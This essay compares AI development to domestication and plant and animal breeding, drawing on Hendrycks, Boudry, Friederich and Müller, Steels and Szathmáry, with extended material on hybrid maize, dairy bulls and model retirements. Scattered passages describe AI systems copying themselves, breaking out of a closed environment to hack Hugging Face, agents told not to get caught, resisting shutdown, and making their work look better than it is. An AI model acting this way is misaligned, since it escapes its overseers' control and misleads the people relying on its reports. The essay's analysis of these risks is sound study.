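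"Selfish" here describes behaviour, not motives. An animal or a program behaves selfishly if what it does helps it multiply, often at the expense of others. Hendrycks gives the example of male lions, which often kill other males' cubs so that the mothers will mate again sooner. A lion that cared for every cub would leave fewer of its own, and genes for such kindness would become rare. By the same definition, an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone without a job is often selfish. The definition therefore covers obedient AI too, since the owner may have asked the system to take over the task.

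Hendrycks argues that natural selection applies to AI because AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions. He counts even the imitation of earlier systems as inheritance. Being useful helps a system spread, but he points out that merely seeming useful or being hard to switch off can help too. An assistant that has become part of a firm's daily operations will probably last longer than one that is easy to deactivate.

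Hendrycks illustrates the effect of competition with a story he labels speculative. A careful company tells its AI agents never to break the law, while a less careful rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options and generally do better, so other companies adopt similar agents. Companies also stop checking their agents' work after months without a correction, because checking costs money. Hendrycks writes that those that resist "will simply be outcompeted".

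His historical evidence comes partly from chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, developed in the 2010s, started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing against itself. It could also learn other games, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Later, language models acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. In each case, developers gave up some understanding of their system for better performance. This supports the claim that competition makes developers accept less control, but it doesn't show that the winning systems are selfish, since AlphaZero does no more to preserve itself than Deep Blue did.

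### Domestication as an answer

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows from this. Their argument relies on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 proposal that evolution can be Darwinian to a greater or lesser degree.

Godfrey-Smith gives every evolving population a position in a "Darwinian space". One dimension is how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A third is whether small changes in design bring small changes in success, so that a population can improve step by step. Populations with suitable values on all of these are standard cases of natural selection, and others are marginal. Most computer viruses, for instance, multiply at different rates but do not mutate.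 Empires grow at different rates, but it is hard to say when an empire has reproduced.

Boudry and Friederich consider AI very different from the standard cases of natural selection. Engineers often replace a whole design at once, whereas a plant population changes in small steps. Companies also borrow from one another, so the family tree of AI systems is tangled. In their view, this makes natural selection much weaker. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide both which variants to try and which to keep.

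The point about borrowing is weaker than the others. Bacteria acquire resistance to antibiotics by taking up genes from unrelated lineages, which speeds their evolution because they don't have to wait for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how an AI system might similarly find useful code elsewhere and incorporate it. Lineages that borrow from one another can therefore still adapt very quickly. Boudry and Friederich's case depends mainly on who does the selecting.

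Boudry and Friederich use the control definition of domestication, under which a population goes feral once people no longer decide which of its members breed. By this test, they argue, AI is still domesticated. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5. It did not come about because GPT-4 made slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. Some engineers use evolutionary search to find better designs, but they still decide when to start the search, what to change and when to abandon it.

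Their main objection is that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. To argue that it applies to AI, he relies on Lewontin's minimal definition, which covers dog breeding as well as selection in the wild. But his evidence that it produces selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses and whatever multiplies fastest prevails. People have bred many dogs for gentleness and obedience, and have killed or refused to breed from dogs that bit people. This selection met Lewontin's conditions, yet it produced the opposite of selfishness.

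Hendrycks mentioned the distinction between natural and artificial selection in an appendix but set it aside as theoretically unimportant. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction does not affect whether evolution occurs, but they rightly argue that it greatly affects which traits evolve. Nobody can predict whether an evolving population will become selfish without knowing what the selectors favour.

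For the same reason, Boudry and Friederich are impatient with descriptions of domestication from the gene's point of view. They accept that the genes of cocker spaniels can loosely be said to manipulate breeders with floppy ears, but they consider this description pointless because people's liking for floppy ears already explains the result. They think the gene's-eye view explains more when no person with intentions does the selecting.

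They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". If an army selects AI systems for their ability to find and kill enemy soldiers, people fully control the systems' reproduction, but the systems are still lethal. Breeders have likewise produced aggressive dogs, such as the American Bully XL, that can endanger their own owners. Domestication in this sense means that people control selection, so the result depends on what those people want and how well they choose.

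Boudry and Friederich expect that if advanced AI systems ever took charge of their own improvement, selection would still not be blind, because those systems would plan their successors. This is less reassuring than it seems, because people would no longer be the breeders. Their dog example depends on human selectors: dogs became gentle because people wanted gentle dogs. Foresight in another selector would not ensure a similar result. The question already has some practical weight, because developers have begun to delegate part of a breeder's work to AI, for example to research agents that rewrite and test their own code.

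### Breeders, ecosystems and a disputed machine

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a more worried analysis, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), of AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish two scenarios in the abstract, which The Living Library reprints as *Evolvable AI*. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

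The distinction is close to Boudry and Friederich's contrast between domesticated and feral. Tierra, a digital world in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time, is an example of the ecosystem kind. Nobody decides which programs should win, yet parasites evolved that used other programs' copying machinery, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. These programs are far simpler than any chatbot. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds the example of the rabies virus in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, its press release on the paper. The virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence.

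They also think some current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario, and their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Because such proofs are impractical, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

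Their system starts with a single coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. Only the code around the model changes. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a new version of its code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs properly and can still edit code.

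Over these rounds the score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Two simpler versions did worse. In one, the original agent wrote every new agent, so improvements never helped produce further ones. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on its latest agent.

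*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry's essay on the PNAS paper, argues that this is still breeding. People chose the tests, and success on the tests largely determines which agents have offspring. The system's design supports his view. Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive, and they ran everything in a closed environment under human supervision.

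Still, those rules partly duplicated a constraint that the designers did not choose. An agent that cannot edit code cannot produce a successor, so it would have left no descendants even without a rule excluding it. Any system that modifies itself selects for the ability to reproduce, whatever its designers want. In this experiment that selection did no harm, because people also wanted agents that could edit code.

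Zhang and colleagues also suggested that future work could let the system change its own selection process. Others have since moved some way in that direction. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems such as Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the promise of whole lineages, much as dairy breeders judge a bull by his daughters' milk. Each step hands over a task that a breeder used to do, though none lets agents choose the tests.

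Human control of the tests has a further limit, which Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, demonstrate with a mathematical model. The model's logic also fits an imaginary desert plant whose seeds either sprout at once or lie dormant. In wet years only the sprouted seeds leave offspring, and in dry years only the dormant ones do. If a fraction *p* of years are wet and a fraction *f* of the seeds sprout, the long-run growth that the plant loses per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

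*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

The loss is zero only when *f* equals *p*. So if 70 per cent of years are wet, 70 per cent of the best plant's seeds sprout.

Suppose half the seeds sprout at first, so growth per generation is about 8 per cent below the best possible. A breeder tries to improve the plant using a faulty weather record that shows 90 per cent of years as wet. Judged by that record, the plant improves at every step as *f* rises from 0.5 towards 0.9. In reality, growth improves only until *f* reaches 0.7, then falls to about 14 per cent below the best possible, which is worse than if the breeder had left the plant alone.

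Lo and Zhao prove that when the target is wrong, generating more variants only brings a population to that target sooner. Natural selection on real results can correct the error, but this may take a long time. Applied to the Darwin Gödel Machine, their model implies that people can choose every test, remain the breeders by any definition, and still get agents they did not want.

### Many selectors instead of one

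Quillette published Boudry's essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* in May 2026, and PNAS published a condensed version as a letter in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in the same journal with *Reply to Boudry*. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how much protection human breeding offers in the meantime.

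Part of the disagreement is about how many people do the selecting. In the original PNAS paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that Boudry and Friederich had assumed centralised control. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. They wrote that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

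Boudry replies that husbandry has usually been decentralised. Medieval crop varieties and most dog breeds came from thousands of people making separate choices, often without any plan, and they were still domesticated. He adds that having a variety of breeders should make it less likely that all AI turns out selfish, just as different owners bred dogs in very different directions.

This is a good argument against the idea that selection is blind, but it does less to show that people can steer the result. Buckley and Burgess each controlled the breeding of their Leicester sheep, yet neither intended the difference that emerged between their flocks. When thousands of people are selecting, one person may decide which variant to keep in one place and have almost no influence on the whole population. Variety among breeders also protects only against traits that some of them do not favour. If they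 all want the cheapest system that does the job, adding more breeders will not produce more kinds of system.

The PNAS paper raised the related point that a company may select a model for docility, but after the model leaves its developer, a platform may select it for holding people's attention and a criminal may select it for getting past filters. Boudry accepts this but insists that people are still doing the selecting. He compares such systems to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive to make money. He gives the same answer when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask who controlled whom as people bred sweeter sugar beet and stronger cannabis. The comparison with tobacco is fair, but it concedes a good deal, because although a smoker buys cigarettes freely in one sense, the manufacturer has shaped what the smoker wants.

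### Judging by outward behaviour

In their reply, Müller and colleagues argued that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems "phenotypically". An organism's phenotype is what it looks like and does, as distinct from its genes, and an AI system's phenotype is its behaviour. People can test that behaviour, but no practical amount of testing will reliably reveal a rare catastrophic failure.

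Owners who test an AI before copying it can miss a rare mistake that becomes frequent once many copies are running. Suppose an AI configured to handle insurance claims makes a ruinous mistake once in 100,000 cases. An insurer that tests it on 1,600 old claims has less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing the mistake. If the insurer then runs a hundred copies, each handling 1,000 claims a day, it should expect about one such mistake every day.

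In a second essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk. He answers that breeders always worked this way. For thousands of years they selected dogs for their looks and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich had conceded in their paper that opaque AI would return engineering to an earlier stage, when breeding experiments could go wrong without warning. They mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

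This shows that people can domesticate something they do not understand. It does not answer the worry about rare disasters, and if anything the potatoes support that worry. Flaws can also spread faster in AI than in crops. An insurer can copy an AI with a flaw no one has tested for into every department in an afternoon, whereas a farmer who bred a poisonous potato had to multiply it over several seasons before many people could eat it, and someone was likely to fall ill in the meantime.

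### Breeding for intelligence

The most serious objection is that people select AI for cognitive ability. Humans control other animals largely through superior intelligence, so selecting for it reduces the advantage on which control depends. Farmers, by contrast, bred cows for milk and maize for larger ears, and giving more milk doesn't make a cow better at escaping. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry believe that people kept control of domesticates because the traits they selected had no effect on that control.

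This is a claim about *r* in the correlated-response formula. The correlation between milk yield and controllability is close to zero, while that between intelligence and controllability is supposed to be negative. Neither the reply nor Boudry's essays give a measurement of the second correlation for AI.

Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have spent decades making them stronger, and the best now play far better than any grandmaster, but they have not become harder to control. He thinks intelligence does not by itself produce a desire to dominate. Someone would have to program such a desire, or it would have to arise through thousands of generations of blind selection.

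Boudry and Hendrycks use the same game to support opposite conclusions because they mean different things by control. Boudry means that a chess program doesn't resist its users, which is true of both Deep Blue and AlphaZero. Hendrycks means that engineers can understand and specify what a program does, and the move to AlphaZero reduced that kind of control without making the program less obedient.

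Chess is also an easy test, because a chess program acts only by choosing moves. Skill at chess gives it no means of affecting anything outside the game. The PNAS paper concerns general abilities, such as writing software and understanding people, which someone could also use to get round a safeguard. The chess example refutes the claim that every increase in ability reduces control, but it provides little evidence about whether increases in these general abilities do.

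Like dog breeders, AI developers deliberately select for controllability, training models to follow instructions as well as to solve problems. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who observes that newer models score better on tests of whether they behave as intended and credits competition for the improvement. If Rinehart is right, direct selection for obedience has so far outweighed any harmful correlation. But those tests measure only outward behaviour, so they may miss rare failures.

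Müller and colleagues add that there is a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. A developer who insists on controllability may make slower progress on ability, just as a chicken breeder who also selects for sound legs makes slower progress on weight. Whether a developer can accept slower progress depends on its rivals.

### Copying without permission

The rest of the exchange concerns AI systems that are not obedient. Müller and colleagues argue that an AI system capable of deceiving people would gain influence over them and could use it to spread copies of itself. Boudry considers talk of deception premature because language models learn from human-written text, and so produce deceptive text where a human character would deceive. He also says that whether a deployed model is copied in the future does not depend on how well it deceives anyone.

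That last claim fits badly with his account of domestication. If owners keep the assistants they like, an assistant that makes its work look better than it is may be copied more than an honest one. The assistant need not intend this, just as a moth does not intend the false eyes on its wings. Hendrycks had the same possibility in mind when he listed seeming useful among the traits that help a system spread.

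Müller and colleagues cite experiments as evidence that the danger is near. In these, AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and installed copies there. They acknowledge that none of this resulted from evolution, but fear that such copying would start it, and that attempts to stamp out the copies would then favour those hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees about the mechanism but expects a lasting contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins outright. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

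A reader of Boudry's second essay raised the July 2026 incident in which a system of agents running on OpenAI models broke out of its closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that an owner can lose control of what its systems do, but not that OpenAI had lost control of which models are trained, copied and released.

The breeder and ecosystem scenarios are easier to define than to tell apart in practice. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), another letter to PNAS, proposes that assessors check five properties of each AI deployment: whether it can start new instances of itself, whether changes persist from one version to the next, what produces those changes, what selects among them, and what access the system has to the outside world. Developers would also keep lineage records, as breeders of pedigree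 animals do. Rana and Singh list market performance alongside survival and evasion among the possible selection pressures.

### Docile systems and constrained owners

Boudry and Friederich also, in effect, use market performance in their argument. They count profit and consumer satisfaction among the criteria that people impose on AI, and so among the reasons to regard it as domesticated. The exchange leaves open whether market pressure is the breeder's own choice or a limit on the breeder.

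Hendrycks claimed that competition decides which AI systems win, and that the winners will be selfish. Boudry and Friederich have a strong reply to the second claim, which is that competition can make AI more obedient as long as people reward obedience. They have less to say against the first. They grant that a market can produce outcomes nobody in it intended, and that human designers may not get the products they would prefer. They also point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition. This bears on what kind of system competition favours, but it does not show that each owner is free to favour a different kind.

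Suppose every insurer's claims software does exactly what the insurer tells it, and customers leave any insurer that takes more than an hour to pay. One insurer would rather have a person read every large claim. It can set up its software that way, but it will lose its customers to faster rivals, so it copies the configuration that pays within the hour. Its managers approve every copy and therefore control reproduction in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but they did not choose the criterion by which they select.

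## When the owner is not the breeder

The insurer's managers decide how many copies of their claims software to run. But another company trained the model inside it and can change or withdraw that model. Many farmers are in a similar position. During the twentieth century, specialist suppliers took over choosing which plants and animals to breed, leaving farmers to decide what to buy and how much of it to raise.

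### Seed that farmers stopped saving

Before the 1930s, a maize farmer in Iowa usually picked good ears from his own harvest and planted their kernels the next spring. This was small-scale selective breeding and cost him little beyond storage, but hybrid maize made it uneconomical.

To produce a hybrid, a breeder first pollinates plants with their own pollen for several generations. The resulting inbred lines are uniform but weak, because each plant carries two matching versions of most of its genes, including some harmful versions. When the breeder crosses two unrelated lines, the offspring inherit different versions of many genes from their two parents. These hybrids are much more vigorous than either parent and nearly identical to one another. But if a farmer sows the grain they produce, each new plant has matching versions of about half the genes that were mismatched in the hybrids. That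 half differs from plant to plant, so the crop is uneven as well as lower-yielding.

The geneticist Sewall Wright worked out the expected loss in 1922. If a hybrid made from *n* inbred lines yields F₁, and the lines themselves yield P on average, the resown grain should yield

F₂ = F₁ − (F₁ − P)/*n*

Suppose the hybrid yields 10 tonnes a hectare and its inbred parents yield 4. If it has two parent lines, the resown grain yields 10 − 6/2 = 7 tonnes. If it has four, as most of the hybrids that farmers bought in the early decades did, the resown grain yields 10 − 6/4 = 8.5 tonnes. In trials that the maize breeder N. P. Neal published in 1935, resown two-line hybrids lost about 30 per cent of their yield and four-line hybrids about 16 per cent. The seed company avoided this loss because it kept the inbred lines and could cross them again every year.

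Farmers switched quickly all the same. According to the geneticist James Crow's *90 Years Ago* (1998), hybrids went from under 10 per cent of Iowa's maize in 1935 to well over 90 per cent four years later. The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the figures for each area:

share at time *t* = K / (1 + e^−(a + b*t*))

K is the share at which adoption levels off, a sets the starting date and b sets the speed. Adoption takes 4.39/b years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of K. Iowa took four years, so its b was about 1.1.

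Alabama's farmers began planting hybrid corn years later. Griliches traced such late starts largely to the suppliers. A hybrid has to suit the local climate, and seed producers first entered the areas where they expected the most profit. Once suitable seed was on sale, the speed of the switch depended partly on how much farmers stood to gain. Farmers therefore influenced how fast hybrids spread, but only after a supplier had decided to breed one for their area. Sutch, in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, gives the weather a larger role. He argues that the droughts of 1934 and especially 1936 led the later adopters to switch, and that improved hybrids then kept adoption going.

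In *First the Seed* (1988), the sociologist Jack Kloppenburg explained why seed companies cared so much about hybrids. Farmers can either sell ordinary grain or plant it, so those who buy ordinary seed once don't need to buy it again. Grain from hybrids can still be sold, but it yields less when replanted, so farmers have a reason to buy new seed every year. Kloppenburg also argued that breeders neglected ordinary maize, which they could have improved and farmers could have gone on saving. If he was right, farmers were comparing hybrids that had years of research behind them with old varieties that had little. Nobody tried to improve ordinary maize on the same scale, so it is hard to say how much of the hybrids' higher yield came from hybrid vigour itself.

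Control has since become concentrated. Bayer and Corteva together sold about 72 per cent of American maize seed in 2018–20, according to *Concentration and Competition in U.S. Agribusiness* (2023), by James MacDonald and two colleagues at the US Department of Agriculture.

### Chickens and bulls

Broiler chickens are bred much like hybrid maize. A breeding company keeps several pedigree lines, selects within each, and then crosses them, usually four, over successive generations. If a pedigree hen leaves 50 breeding daughters, each of these leaves 50 more, and each of those hatches 130 chicks for meat, the first hen has 325,000 great-grandchildren on farms, all affected by the decision to breed from her. The company generally sells only males from some lines and only females from others, so its customers can produce broilers but cannot reproduce the lines. Two companies, Aviagen and Cobb-Vantress,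 hold the lines from which most of the world's commercial broilers descend.

Nearly all American broilers are raised under contracts in which a processing company owns the birds and supplies the chicks and feed, while the grower provides the sheds and labour. MacDonald's earlier *Technology, Organization, and Financial Performance in U.S. Broiler Production* (2014) found that roughly a fifth of growers had only one such company in their area. A grower whose birds go lame may be able to adjust the lighting, but he can't choose a breed with stronger legs for the next flock.

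Dairy farmers have kept much more freedom. They own their cows and can buy semen from any bull on the market. But artificial insemination allows one bull to father tens of thousands of calves, so farmers everywhere can use the same few bulls, and published rankings help them agree on which. A ranking rests on a selection index, which multiplies a bull's estimated genetic merit for each trait, *g*, by a weight, *w*, and adds the results:

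I = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + …

Suppose bull A's daughters are expected to give 800 kg more milk than average but score 2 points lower for fertility, while bull B's are expected to give 500 kg more and score 2 points higher. An index that values milk at 10p a kilogram and ignores fertility puts A ahead by £80 to £50. If the index also values each fertility point at £20, B leads by £90 to £40. Whoever sets the weights strongly influences which bull has more calves, even though farmers make every purchase. The US Department of Agriculture's first economic index, in 1971, counted only milk and fat. Its successor, Net Merit, added fertility in 2003, after decades of declining fertility.

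Yue, Dechow and Liu (2015), in *A limited number of Y chromosome lineages*, traced the male ancestry of 62,897 Holstein bulls born in North America between 1950 and 2013. Every bull then in use for artificial insemination descended, father to son, from one of two bulls born in 1880. In the 2010s, 51.06 per cent of Holstein bulls descended in the male line from Round Oak Rag Apple Elevation and 48.78 per cent from Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, both bulls of the 1960s. Penstate Ivanhoe Star's line had fallen to 0.16 per cent. It had supplied more than 10 per cent of active bulls as recently as the 1990s, according to Hoard's Dairyman's *Three “young” bulls*.

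Counting male lines exaggerates the loss of genetic variation. Some lines die out by chance in any population, and a bull inherits most of his other chromosomes from ancestors outside his male line. A better measure is effective population size, N, the number of randomly mating animals that would lose genetic variation at the same rate. Scientific American's *From Two Bulls, Nine Million Dairy Cows* puts N below 50 for American Holsteins. Inbreeding rises by about 1/(2N) per generation, which for these cattle is at least 1 per cent.

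In 2016 Heather Adams and colleagues found that Chief had passed on a mutation that kills embryos with two copies of it. They estimated that it had caused 525,000 lost pregnancies worldwide over 35 years, at a cost of $420 million. But they also estimated that his genes had added about $30 billion worth of milk, so farmers who used him were not making a mistake.

Boudry expects a multitude of breeders to produce variety. Buckley's and Burgess's flocks are evidence for this, since the two men judged their sheep by eye and ended up with different flocks. But thousands of dairy farmers who shared a ranking chose much the same bulls. Companies that choose AI models from the same public league tables could converge in the same way, even if no supplier forces them to.

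Some of the lost variety can be recovered. In *Reconstitution and modernization of lost Holstein male lineages*, Dechow, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe reviving two vanished male lines from semen in a gene bank. In *Penn State, NAGP identify, reconstitute lost Holstein lines*, Dechow told the trade paper Feedstuffs that breeding this diversity back into modern herds was a long-term prospect and might fail.

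### Rented models and saved weights

With a closed model, the supplier keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests to them. An insurer that uses one has few choices. It can rewrite the instructions, connect other tools and change the payment limit, and for some models it can pay the supplier for fine-tuning. It cannot copy the weights, so when it starts a hundred more instances of its claims software, it is only sending more requests to the supplier's model.

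The supplier of a closed model has more control over its product than a seed company has, because customers receive only the model's answers, while a bag of hybrid seed contains the genes themselves. Competitors have also sometimes obtained a seed company's parent lines. In 1994 an American appeals court upheld an award of about $47 million to the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred because a rival had developed its own maize from Pioneer's secret parent stock. The nearest equivalent for a closed model is distillation, or training another model on its answers, and suppliers' terms commonly forbid customers to build competing models that way.

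An open-weight model is more like saved seed. Its developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run, alter and share them, subject to the licence. Copying weights is also more reliable than saving seed, because the thousandth copy works as well as the first.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined what people do with this freedom, using the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. People who upload a modified model can name the model they started from in a tag, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Thirteen of its 18 direct offspring were quantizations, compressed versions that need less memory, and the other five were fine-tuned. Only two of the 18, both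 fine-tuned, had offspring of their own. Some other lineages ran to nearly 40 generations. The ten largest trees grew along S-shaped curves, as the use of hybrid maize did.

Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and type of task, as a stand-in for DNA. Models in the same family had more in common than models paired at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite, because each sibling would change in its own way. People must therefore have made similar changes to different copies.

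The changes had clear directions. Parent and offspring had different licences in 15 per cent of 320,065 pairs. The offspring usually replaced a licence with commercial or other restrictions, such as Google's Gemma licence, with a more permissive one, such as Apache 2.0, sometimes against the parent's terms. A single ordering of the 20 most common licences accounted for 84 per cent of these changes. Lists of supported languages shrank towards English alone. Model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and risks, were about half as long for offspring as for parents, and about 30 per cent of derived models had cards whose wording suggested that software wrote the text.

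However, these are changes in labels, and a model labeled only for English may still write good French. The study records what people changed when they made a new version, not whether versions with a given label had more offspring, so it is better evidence of directed variation than of selection. Some of the drift may not reflect the uploaders' preferences. If a popular fine-tuning program writes the model card by default, its programmers have influenced thousands of models without choosing any of them. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that changes to Hugging Face can alter what people report.

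The trees show people copying and modifying models in ways that a closed model's customers cannot. But each tree starts with a base model that somebody, often a large company, had to train. A farmer who saves seed can keep growing his variety, but no one is obliged to breed him a better one. Likewise, an owner who relies on open weights controls the copying but usually depends on the original developer for the next generation.

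### When a supplier withdraws a model

Closed models go out of use when their suppliers stop running them. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that on 11 December it would remove the models GPT-5 and o3 from its API, the service through which customers' software uses its models. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that requests to a retired model produce an error and that customers' fine-tuned versions stop working on the same day. Customers who move from GPT-5 mini to the recommended replacement pay $1 instead of 25 cents per million tokens (word fragments) of input, and $5 instead of $2 for output, though OpenAI also offers a cheaper model that may be good enough for some jobs.

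Google sometimes switches customers to a newer model itself. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), it redirects requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones from 1 December 2026. The customer's software continues to work, but its answers, speed and cost can change. An insurer that gets an error at least knows that its old configuration has gone. If Google redirects its requests instead, the instructions stay the same but different weights process the claims, so the insurer is running a variant that it may never have tested.

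A model's retirement date has little to do with how well it serves a particular customer. OpenAI says it will generally retire models that are two generations old, to free computing capacity for newer ones. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 will leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026 under this policy. Some users objected, as others had when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and one called it "the last great writing model". A configuration can therefore win every test its owner sets and still have no copies in use a year later. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, much as a gene bank stores semen, but that promise does not entitle customers to keep using them.

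A supplier can also withdraw its models from a single customer. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, a popular programming tool, on 12 November. SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor two weeks before the notice (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited period to cancel after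 a change of ownership. OpenAI also refused to supply Cursor with any new models before the cutoff.

The developers who used Cursor had no part in this quarrel, but they had alternatives. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), they could pay OpenAI directly and connect their own accounts, although some features, including autocomplete and cloud agents, would not work that way. They could also install OpenAI's programming extension or switch to another supplier's model. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share at only 5 per cent. Engadget reported this as a share of customers, while Tom's Guide reported it as a share of model traffic.

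OpenAI never made the cutoff. It extended access at the deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the tool, now named Grok Build, will offer the whole GPT-6 family, including the advanced Astra model, with stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's suggestion that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public, but adds that nothing confirms it.

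### How far buyers steer suppliers

Suppliers need customers, so customers can influence what suppliers breed. Farming offers some support for this. Griliches found that farmers adopted hybrids faster where they had more to gain, and infertile cows cost dairy farmers money, which gave the makers of breeding indexes a reason to include fertility. More recently, Dutch supermarkets moved their fresh chicken to slower-growing birds, and breeding companies supplied the birds. But a few retail chains set that criterion, and the growers still raised the birds they were sent.

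Buyers are also limited to the products on offer. Suppose insurers want a model that reliably passes doubtful claims to a person, but all three available models do this equally badly. The selection differential for that trait, S in the breeder's equation, is then zero however much the insurers spend, and they choose whichever model is fastest or cheapest. They can ask for the missing feature, and an AI supplier can respond much faster than a breeder waiting for the next generation of chickens. But the supplier has most reason to add a feature that many customers want or that one very large customer insists on.

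If revenue did change OpenAI's mind about Cursor, the affair is evidence that buyers have power. But that buyer was SpaceX, which controlled a product many developers use every day. A developer who preferred one of OpenAI's models had much less power. Small customers have influence mainly because they can leave. A maize farmer who still had his own seed could turn down a hybrid for a season if the price was too high, but once he had stopped saving seed, he could only change suppliers.

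Open weights can give an AI owner the same protection. An insurer that keeps a tested open-weight configuration in reserve can refuse a price rise or postpone a rushed replacement, even if it seldom runs the reserve. It has to keep the instructions up to date, retain staff or a contractor who can run the model, and test it regularly on recent claims. It pays for this even in years when nothing goes wrong, like a farmer who stores seed he may never sow.

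## Domesticates that spread by pleasing people

A supplier that wants to keep its customers pays attention to what they like, but people sometimes like things that do them no good. That is why Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's question about sugar beet and cannabis, who controlled whom, also matters for AI. According to The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, their paper mentions language models in this context because the models can exploit people's desire for affection and attention.

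Boudry answers that people choose poodles for their fluffiness, and that saying poodle genes manipulate them adds nothing. He and Friederich made the same argument about cocker spaniels. He is right about poodles. Most owners know that the coat means regular grooming bills and would still buy another poodle, so their liking for the coat explains the breed's success. The two descriptions lead to different predictions when people choose something that, on reflection, they would rather not choose. Going by people's own aims, we would expect the variant to become rarer, but going by the features that prompt the choice, we would expect it to spread. This suggests that the replicator's viewpoint explains something only where people keep choosing a variant against their considered interests, meaning what they would want for themselves once they knew the results and had time to think. A single mistake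 or an outsider's disapproval is not enough to meet this test.

Sugar beet fails this test. Breeders raised its sugar content from about 6 per cent of the root's weight around 1800 to about 18 per cent today. But refined beet sugar is the same substance as refined cane sugar, so a sweeter beet does not make a cake more tempting. It gives factory owners the higher sugar yield per tonne that they wanted. Many people eat more sugar than they would like, but they would still do so if all of it came from cane.

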